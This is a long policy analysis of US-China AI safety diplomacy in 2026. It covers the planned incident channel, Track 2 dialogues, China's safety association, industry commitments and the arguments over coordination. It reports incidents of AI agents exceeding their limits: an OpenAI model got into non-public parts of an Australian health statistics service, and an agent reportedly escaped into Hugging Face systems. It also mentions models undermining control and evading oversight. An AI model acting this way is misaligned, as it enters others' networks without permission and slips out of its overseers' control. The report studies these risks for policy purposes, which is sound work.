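Bessent described a new round of AI dialogue with China in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, he said that the government had begun the dialogue on Trump's orders and that Washington and Beijing were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. The talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports him saying that the American side would focus on superintelligence in talks with the Chinese during the APEC meeting in Shenzhen.

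Neither government is known to have announced that the dialogue then took place. On 17 November, a day before the APEC meeting opened, they had still not given a date for the dialogue. A week later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next session in Caixin as planned for November. Abiri may have written the article before the summit, so this is weak evidence of a delay. Bessent and He could also have held a session in Shenzhen without publicising it. No list of participants or separate text from a November round is public.

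Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had also called for deeper cooperation on AI in a speech to business leaders that week. Xinhua's longer Chinese account adds that Trump proposed more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a remark missing from the English version. It lists He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, among those present.

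Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation. His position that week seems to have been that the US and China could cooperate on AI but should not adopt common rules for it.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails. However, the site is a news aggregator, neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions such an agreement, and nobody has published the guardrails. The article also reports Trump as saying that he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence but did not go into a definition. Without a definition, it would be hard to agree on rules for superintelligence.

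Bessent reported a narrower understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, but if China shares it, it extends the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons. Xinhua's accounts include only Xi's general remark about human control, which might refer to military decisions or to AI as a whole.

This was the latest of several results that only one government had announced.

| Result | Who announced it | What the other side said |
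|---|---|---|
| Official AI dialogue, May 2026 | China | Trump and Bessent confirmed it only in interviews |
| Incident line, 20–21 September | United States | China confirmed a channel on 26 September |
| "Super intelligence" as the agreed term | United States | China "respects" the term but does not use it |
| Checks on models before release as a topic | United States | Not in China's public summary |
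| Humans in all military decisions that use AI | United States | Xi spoke of human control in general |
| Trump's wish to cooperate on "super intelligence" | China | Trump also warned against regulation |

Since September, most of the specific claims have come from Bessent, while China has confirmed the general framework. China has not commented on his other claims but may confirm them later, as it confirmed the incident channel only after Xi had met Trump. Until it does, Bessent's longer list is a better guide to what the United States wants from the talks than to what China has accepted.

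### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the official talks, but it is unclear whether it is running yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it already was. Five weeks later, Bessent said the governments were still setting it up. Rudd may have been referring to an exchange of contact details between officials, and Bessent to a full system.

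For such a channel to work, the two sides first have to agree on a threshold for how serious an event must be to report. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the server had been in Guangzhou, a threshold based on deaths or financial damage would not have required a warning. But Chinese security staff would have seen an American system inside a government computer and might well have taken it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche fears this kind of mistake and argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A better threshold would include any AI system that enters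 the other country's networks without permission, however small the harm.

Each government also has to name a person or office that is on duty at all hours, can understand a technical message, and can reach someone with the power to act on it. Bessent and He Lifeng may be the right people to negotiate the channel, but neither can staff it around the clock.

Bessent said a warning should go out "promptly," which is too vague to replace a deadline in hours. How quickly a warning arrives also depends on how soon each government learns of an incident from its own companies. Chinese network operators have only hours to report, but California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days, and their reports go to the state, not the federal government. Even if the US government promised to warn Beijing within a day of learning about an incident, the incident might be two weeks old by then.

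Finally, the recipient of a warning would have a duty to answer. It would only need to confirm within an hour that the message had arrived, say who was looking into it, and give a time for the next contact. It would not have to accept blame or even know what had happened. Without a reply, the side that sent the warning cannot tell whether the other is investigating, has misunderstood, or is preparing to retaliate.

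By mid-November the governments had not disclosed any of these four terms, including who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident and what should happen after an alert. They may have settled some of them in private. There are good reasons to keep a duty officer's phone number secret, but it makes less sense to keep the definition of an incident secret, because AI companies will usually discover an incident first and need to know what to report.

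### The call that China did not take

An emergency line between the two countries has already failed. In late January 2023 a Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted into American airspace over Alaska and then crossed the continental United States. Washington said it was spying, while China said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Immediately afterwards, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its Defence Ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

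Three of the four requirements were hardly an issue. Nobody doubted that the event was serious, and the Pentagon knew whom it wanted to reach and asked without delay. The two defence ministries also had a secure telephone link, in place since 2008. They lacked only a duty to answer, and China stayed silent in protest. Biden and Xi announced the restoration of military contacts at Woodside nine months later.

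If the balloon really was off course, Chinese officials could have called before the Americans asked about it, but they are not known to have done so. A government would face a similar choice if an AI model developed in its country escaped into foreign networks. Warning other countries early might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the government would have to admit a failure and perhaps reveal what the model could do.

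The US and China kept up some contact in 2023. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke to Wang Yi, then China's top diplomat, the day before the US shot down a Chinese balloon, and the two met in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. This suggests that an AI channel should have a second recipient in another ministry, in case one side punishes the other by not answering through the first recipient.

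The value of written rules for a US-China AI channel is easy to overstate. The usual model for such a channel is the Moscow-Washington hotline, which opened in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has suggested something like a "red telephone", the hotline's popular name, although it carried encrypted written messages. The hotline agreement required each government to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but did not oblige the leader to reply. Leaders used it because they feared what might happen if they stayed silent. Operators at both ends exchanged test messages every hour, so a fault or a refusal would have come to light long before a crisis. Washington and Beijing could test the AI channel in the same way without first agreeing on what counts as an incident.

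## What unofficial dialogue has changed

Organisers of unofficial US-China dialogue most often credit it with the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials who worked on the statement attribute it mainly to their own negotiations. Judging between the two accounts requires some idea of what a dialogue can achieve and what would count as evidence.

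### Five steps from talk to lower risk

| Step | What it might look like | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Participants understand each other better | An American learns that Chinese experts worry about the same kind of software failure | Only what participants say |
| They publish a shared text | A glossary or a declaration | The text and its signatories |
| An institution or company changes its practice | A laboratory starts testing its models for deception | Published policies and test results |
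| A government adopts the idea | A leaders' statement, a rule or a treaty | The official text, but seldom the drafts |
| Risk falls | An accident or a war does not happen | Almost nothing |

Evidence that unofficial dialogue made a difference gets weaker with each step from the talks themselves to their effects on companies, governments and safety. Many participants report better understanding, but people who have travelled to Munich for three days of talks are unlikely to say they learned nothing. A declaration at least shows that its signatories agreed on the words. If a company later changes its practice, the declaration is only one possible cause, along with regulators, customers and competitors. Influence on governments is harder to trace because they have even more advisers and often keep their drafts secret for decades. Effects on safety are also hard to establish, because nobody can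 observe an accident that an agreement prevented.

### Four tests of influence

Governments sometimes adopt an idea that a dialogue has discussed simply because the idea was already popular. Four tests help to show whether the dialogue made a difference:

- The idea appeared in the dialogue before it appeared in official policy or company practice.
- The wording matches, especially where it is unusual.
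- People who attended the dialogue carried the idea to those who adopted it.
- No simpler explanation fits.

The last test matters most, because an obvious idea can pass the others by coincidence.

Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, has given an unusually clear account of how a dialogue can help. In 2022 China cut off direct military talks. Beran says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that American officials then floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about how to resume the talks, at what level and on what topics. They took the results back to official channels and negotiated the deal that Biden and Xi announced at Woodside. The dialogue served to test ideas that came from the government. Beran will soon lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several dialogues, but she was describing her work as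 an official. No official has given a comparable account of a dialogue on AI.

### The 2024 nuclear statement

The Brookings-Tsinghua group discussed nuclear weapons in some depth. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar, describes how the dialogue worked. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these memos had the most impact because they undercut a common argument for haste. If each side believes the other doesn't understand the dangers and will deploy military AI carelessly, both have a reason to cut corners.

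Jacquelyn Schneider, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about accidents without revealing which country had caused them. Even the first game included AI and nuclear weapons, and the teams were willing to discuss both. In later games, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Schneider and Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who led the American team, give the dialogue closer ties to California than its funding alone would suggest.

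In April 2024, seven months before the presidents met in Lima, Brookings reported the two teams' understanding that humans must make the final decision on nuclear use.

Participants differ in how much credit they claim. Kahl said only that the team was proud to see the presidents endorse the principle. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says the dialogue laid the groundwork for the decision over five years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, told NPR that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, traced the statement to their glossary. Forrest's claim is the easiest to check, and it looks wrong because the glossary came out in August 2024, when the governments had already been negotiating for months.

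Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Biden administration pushed hard to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, but Beijing was unreceptive at first. The Chinese disliked the export controls and saw AI mainly as a competition. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised the subject with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Beijing gradually concluded that the world expected the two powers to show leadership and that it had little to lose by talking. Gewirtz doesn't know "whether we wore them down or won them over".

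Sullivan's essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) says that the one-sentence statement took more than a year to negotiate. China distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and agreeing meant departing from the position of Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for official ones, and does not credit them with the statement. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise attributes the statement to "a year of grinding diplomacy".

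The idea of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons predates the dialogue. In September 2019, a month before the Brookings-Tsinghua group first met, Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, said publicly that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. The United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons in 2022. In June 2023 Sullivan announced that Washington would seek a global accord to keep a human involved in decisions to use them, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. By the time of the Woodside summit, experts were calling nuclear command the obvious place to start. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quotes one as saying, "Even the craziest dictator can probably agree."

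The wording of the Lima statement gives slightly more support to the idea that the dialogue had an effect. The three Western governments had promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which would include the analysis given to a president. The Lima statement and the understanding that Brookings reported cover only the decision itself. But negotiators looking for the least demanding version of a familiar principle would probably have settled on the same scope without the dialogue.

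It is hard to show that anyone carried the idea from the dialogue into government. Kahl moved in the opposite direction, from a senior Pentagon post to leading the American team. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who heads the Tsinghua centre, could certainly reach senior officials, but there is no public evidence that she took this proposal to them.

American policy and a year of official persuasion explain why the United States wanted the statement better than they explain why China accepted it. At a press briefing in Lima, a reporter noted that China had refused earlier that year to sign a text from Seoul on AI and nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. According to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan replied that only Beijing could explain its decision.

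The dialogue may have helped, because after five years China had a group of more than twenty experts who had studied the question and could tell officials that the American proposal was not a trap. Xiao Qian, a founding member of the Chinese team, told the webinar that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the governments had limited its progress. Sun Chenghao's chapter in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) praises the presidents' consensus but does not credit the dialogue. The dialogue probably made it easier for China to agree, but Shanahan's claim that the statement would have been impossible without Track 2 goes well beyond the evidence.

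It is even less certain whether the statement reduced the risk of nuclear war. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching missiles distracts from more realistic threats. Sullivan presented the statement as a first step towards wider talks, but these have not followed. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that China refused to discuss the growth of its arsenal at the Beijing summit.

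### The China AI Safety and Development Association

International contacts had a clearer effect on China's own institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to show how a few well-connected experts created the China AI Safety and Development Association. These experts include Fu, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

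In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI, which Chinese academics and business leaders signed. That October the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began. In November, at the official summit at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes, state bodies that study and test advanced models. Some of the Chinese experts began to want one for China.

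Several of them said so publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024, in response to remarks by the American-based scientist Max Tegmark. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that claimed the title. The association is a network, so the government did not have to choose among them. It appeared in Paris in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit.

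The association's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign safety institutes, and it also advises the government. In mid-2025 it had no apparent staff, budget or research team of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time staff and a budget of about $68 million a year. The association's listed telephone number was at Tsinghua University, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

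In July 2025 the association organised the first plenary session on safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference. There, an official of China's central planning agency said the association's founders had acted "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support.

The best evidence that dialogue contributed is who was involved. Yao is one of IDAIS's founders, and Xue signed some of its statements. The association's launch document also resembles those statements in wording, asking scientists and governments to agree on red lines and on early warnings for AI that could threaten humanity. But the idea of a safety institute came from the British and American governments, at an official summit. Singer and colleagues also think the Chinese government backed the association mostly because it wanted a place in international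 discussions, which is a simpler explanation than that it changed its mind about catastrophic risks.

Two of the three authors, Singer and Guest, have worked on unofficial dialogue themselves and might be inclined to see its influence, but they acknowledged in June 2025 that the association had not yet changed domestic policy. A more promising sign came in March 2026, when the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety that, unlike the association, can draft national standards. AI Safety in China reports that the group's chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and that one of its vice-chairs is Wei Kai. Wei had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai eight months earlier.

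### What companies promise and what they test

Californian developers had begun to write rules for dangerous models before the IDAIS scientists first met. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. In these policies, a company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and what it will do once a model has them. At the official AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to set such thresholds. Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. 01.AI and MiniMax joined around the Paris summit.

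China's AI Industry Alliance, which works under the industry ministry's guidance, produced a domestic version in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models and support research on frontier safety. In July 2025 a revised text added promises to take part in international dialogue and to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which it did not define. It also dropped the original's specific references to agents and robots. Five more companies had signed by then.

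| | Chinese industry commitments | Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Californian companies' policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | 22 companies by July 2025 | One state-backed laboratory, writing with Concordia AI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, each with its own |
| Dangers it names | Misuse in high-risk settings, without thresholds | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-copying, collusion between AIs, and AI research beyond human control | Mainly biological and chemical weapons and hacking; some cover AI research or deception |
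| What triggers action | Not stated | Early-warning indicators and red lines | Thresholds that each company sets |
| Published evidence | Short, general summaries of practice | Tests of 18 leading models | Test reports for major models |
| Legal force | None | None | SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it |

The Chinese commitments seem to have come from Californian company policies through an official summit, so unofficial dialogue may have played little part. The commitments have had only a modest effect on practice so far. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks were "nowhere near the level" of American ones. He thinks regulation is part of the reason, because Chinese companies must do so much work on content that they do little voluntary testing, while American companies, which had few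 legal duties until recently, put more effort into it.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is better evidence that dialogue has had an influence. The scientists' Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines on self-copying, deception, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and all four subjects appear in the framework sixteen months later. The laboratory co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai that month, and some of its researchers signed the statement, as did Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. But most of these ideas could have come from Californian companies' published policies, and a state-backed laboratory's framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

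A framework also doesn't make models safer by itself. Concordia AI runs a platform that tests leading models for severe risks. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These indices combine a model's abilities with its safeguards, so a rise may mean that the models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards improved.

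Chinese companies took some practical steps in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's newsletters mention a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and curbs on Kimi's use for hacking. By then the hacking ability of frontier models had alarmed both governments, which could explain the companies' caution without any influence from unofficial dialogue.

There is even less sign that dialogue has changed Californian companies. None of the leading ones has publicly agreed to the scientists' 2023 demand to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety.

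### Shared science

The *International AI Safety Report* is a joint assessment of what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm. The series began as an official project, ordered by governments at Bletchley Park, but independent experts write it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list China, but not the United States, among the more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated advisers for the second edition.

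Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both founders of IDAIS, advised on the 2026 edition alongside Berkeley's Stuart Russell, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped to write it. The companies that reviewed it included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese developers. The report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't represent any government's position, but it gives the two sides a common text on which to base their arguments. Xiao Qian cited it in 2026 when proposing that China and the United States concentrate on AI's role in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

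Recognising each other's test results would be a larger step. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found, for example, that a new Kimi model could not help a novice make a nerve agent, an American testing body would accept the result without repeating the work. The two bodies would first need to agree on the questions, how long to let the model work and whether to remove its safeguards, since each choice can change the result. The American side would also have to trust the laboratory to report its results honestly.

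Chinese bodies have proposed mutual recognition of safety tests more than once. An action plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference called for shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing. Zhou Bowen raised the idea again at the first meeting of TC260's new group in March 2026, according to AI Safety in China. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. The benchmark's first results that year covered only agents that run on personal devices, so foreigners had few frontier results to recognise.

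The two countries have no known arrangement for mutual recognition. Sheehan suggests starting with general information about testing methods, because learning how to test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee in November 2026 that the official dialogue would share such methods. Delegates to the committee's Track 2 dialogue had asked for compatible testing a year earlier. Other influences are possible, since the Chinese action plan came three months before the delegates' text and Mythos had given Washington its own pressing reason to talk about testing.

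### The red lines and other disappointments

The scientists' red lines have had the least success in government regulation, where success mattered most. No government is known to have adopted them as binding limits in the nearly three years since the Beijing meeting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, but it does not ban any of the abilities on the scientists' list. In China, TC260's published priorities for 2026 include the safety of agents and humanlike chatbots but do not mention red lines.

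Meanwhile, AI models moved closer to the red lines. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 said that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them, behaviour the scientists had hoped to rule out sixteen months earlier. Their proposals may still have helped to shape voluntary frameworks, but companies can change the limits they set for themselves under such frameworks.

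The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 were a failure for unofficial dialogue as well as for diplomacy. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was partly meant to ease the way to such meetings, but Ryan Hass, who took part in it, later called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast. He said that it was diplomatically unprepared and that the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Unofficial talks are meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and they had been under way for nearly five years.

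Many other meetings have produced nothing that outsiders can assess. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told NPR that she had joined several "very substantive" Track 2 discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She values them partly because participants do not have to reach a public consensus. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that such talks can gain time and prepare for later progress, but need support from both governments to work.

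### Who has an interest in the story

Organisers need donors, so they have an incentive to claim credit for a presidential statement, which is much easier to present to donors than a slightly better understanding of the word "autonomy". They may also sincerely overrate their part, because they remember their own meetings and did not see the official negotiations. Former officials have the opposite bias. Sullivan and Gewirtz remember their own and their colleagues' efforts, and an official who takes an idea from a dialogue has little reason to say so. Their silence about Track 2 is therefore only weak evidence against its influence.

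Much of the English-language evidence about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI. Concordia also tests models, co-hosts dialogues and co-wrote the Shanghai framework, so it has a stake in showing that this work matters. Its own monitoring has nevertheless produced some discouraging results.

Secrecy makes all these claims harder to check. Meserole said that the Brookings-Tsinghua group deliberately published nothing for its first few years because privacy helped to build trust. That was probably wise, but it means that nobody outside the group can date its ideas, compare its early memos with what the governments later agreed, or identify rounds in which the teams made no progress.

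Unofficial dialogue may have helped produce the incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. They returned to the subject in Munich in early 2026, and Xiao Qian, whose centre was one of the hosts, was publicly urging better communication about major AI incidents before Trump went to Beijing in May. The timing is consistent with the workshop having had some influence, but crisis hotlines are more than sixty years old, and alarm over Mythos could explain the channel without any workshop. The Shanghai meeting used the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who attended and could have carried its ideas to a government.

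## The arguments over safety coordination between competitors

People who favour cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety often want different things. *Safety coordination* covers any arrangement in which each side considers the other's measures against AI risks when setting its own. The two sides might read each other's test results, for example, or sign a treaty that caps how large a model anyone may train.

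### Parallel action, exchange of information and agreed limits

Under *parallel action*, each side improves safety at home and learns from the other without a joint commitment. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory could read Anthropic's published tests for knowledge of biological weapons and run similar ones on Chinese models. Under an *exchange of information*, each side is also expected to tell the other things it could not easily find out alone, as with the incident channel announced in September 2026. *Agreed limits* restrict what each side may build or do, on condition that the other accepts the same restriction.

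Parallel action, information exchange and agreed limits differ in what happens when the other side stops. A government that took parallel action for its own reasons carries on as before. One that was exchanging information loses a source. One that had accepted a limit can drop it too, but by then it may have fallen behind a rival that cheated for a year.

The United States and China have no agreed limits on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has proposed some in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its proposal, the two countries would lead a coalition that caps the number of computing operations used to train a model, restricts dangerous research and tracks AI chips to check that members comply.

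MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was parallel action that the presidents announced together, rather than the limit it appears to be. Each government wanted humans to control nuclear decisions whatever the other did. The two negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy.

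The case for coordination has four premises: some AI risks threaten both sides, the two sides can discuss some topics without advancing a rival's capabilities, talks can make progress, and both sides can benefit without trusting each other. Parallel action can still make sense if the last two are in doubt, but agreed limits require all four.

### Do some AI risks threaten both sides?

A terrorist group that built a biological weapon with an AI model's help would endanger Shanghai as much as San Francisco. Even Chris McGuire, one of the sharpest critics of a deal with Beijing, accepts this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

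Officials in Beijing and Washington may not mean the same thing by "safety", which would make coordination difficult. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin writes that contacts close to Chinese regulators described the working definition of safety as security and control of information. The leading laboratories generally treated safety as obeying government rules. They gave fairly little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

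Older documents reflect the same thinking. A safety benchmark by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American evaluators usually ask instead whether a model helps someone build a weapon more than a search engine already does.

The first of two replies is that Chinese concern about extreme risks is real and seems to be growing. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems, according to Concordia AI. Two months later Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must always remain under human control. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic's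 Jack Clark found similar to his own company's. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many more statements, including a warning that AI could in the long term cause human extinction. However, MIRI wants a treaty and looked for encouraging remarks, so its collection shows that the concern exists but not how common it is. Speeches at international meetings may also be aimed at foreign audiences.

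The other reply is that competitors need to share only one danger to coordinate. Graylin expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists who misuse AI for hacking or for biological and chemical attacks than to proposals about runaway AI. Focusing on misuse preserves the premise of a shared danger but leaves out loss of control, which worries many Californian safety researchers most.

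Accidents may persuade Chinese officials more than arguments do. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University cites a recent test in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An open-weight Chinese model from Z.AI helped contain the agent.

### Can the two sides talk without helping a rival?

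*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes two kinds of leak. *Proliferation* spreads knowledge of how to build AI with stronger offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) abilities, as when an engineer explains a training trick over dinner. *Unintended capabilities disclosure* reveals, against a government's wishes, how strong its country's AI already is. An engineer who lets slip that an unreleased model can hack into banks causes this kind of leak, even if nobody learns how to build such a model.

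Safety research can also leak useful knowledge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model less likely to misbehave but also more useful, including to an army. Guest and Williams add that research into models' inner workings, which some scientists pursued for safety, seems to have helped others build models that handle longer texts.

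Disclosure can do harm. A rival can attack a weakness it learns about, and can respond to a strength by preparing a defence or competing elsewhere. A rival that was cautious because it did not know what it faced may become bolder. The effect on the AI race is less clear. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

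They then list topics that carry little risk of either leak, such as how companies organise outside audits, what regulators have learned and how an accident might unfold. They also list a few technical subjects, such as ways to stop models from seeking power and to detect odd behaviour. They would even share details of tests for abilities that help a model evade oversight.

A safe topic is of little use if only one side cares about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they collected in April 2024 and read line by line in the original languages. They extracted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and labelled each by the risk or type of governance it discussed, using an adapted version of a Georgetown University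 classification. Two of the researchers independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

"Strong" overlap meant that most or all passages on a subject agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. The table compares some of these ratings with the topics that Guest and Williams consider fairly safe.

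| Topic that carries little risk of a leak | Overlap between Chinese and American documents |
|---|---|
| How to organise model evaluations | Moderate |
| Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail | Moderate |
| Outside audits | Moderate |
| Lessons from registering or licensing models | Moderate |
| Ways a model's dangerous abilities could lead to catastrophe | Moderate |
| Risk assessment before release | Weak |

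Reliability, openness towards users, consultation with interested groups and the use of AI to improve safety received strong ratings, but these are easy to agree on. The weak ratings are more informative, and include those for privacy, controls on chips and data, risk assessment and the disclosure of information. The last two are the central duties in California's SB 53.

The study became dated quickly because 161 of its 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a 2023 order by Biden that has since been rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also left out state and city policies, so California appears only through the model reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They did not formally measure how consistently different readers applied the labels, and they warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Siddiqui works for the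 Safe AI Forum, which organises such dialogues.

The most practical suggestion for coordination is to discuss different topics in different forums. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep criminals and terrorists from obtaining models. Standards bodies would deal with ordinary product safety, and an industry coalition on marking AI-generated content could admit Chinese companies. Track 2 groups would compare newer ideas, such as rules that apply only to models trained with at least a certain amount of compute.

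Testing is the safe topic that most easily becomes unsafe, because a test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build that ability. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to have it. Singer would set stricter limits, with neither side explaining how it extracts sensitive data from models or sharing the specialised biological knowledge it feeds into them.

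Sheehan's principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety as a percentage, and the engineers who could best estimate the trade-off work for companies that have their own secrets to protect. Guest and Williams also leave out espionage against the people who attend the talks. Their list shows that talks with a careful agenda need not leak secrets, which is enough for discussing audits and regulation but less reassuring for detailed work on biological tests.

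### Can talks make progress?

Official talks with China have broken down over the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, a collision between military aircraft and a visit to Taiwan, all unrelated to the subjects under discussion. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research centre GovAI, therefore asked 13 experts in 2026 which AI topics could survive such shocks. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six were involved in Track 2 work on AI safety.

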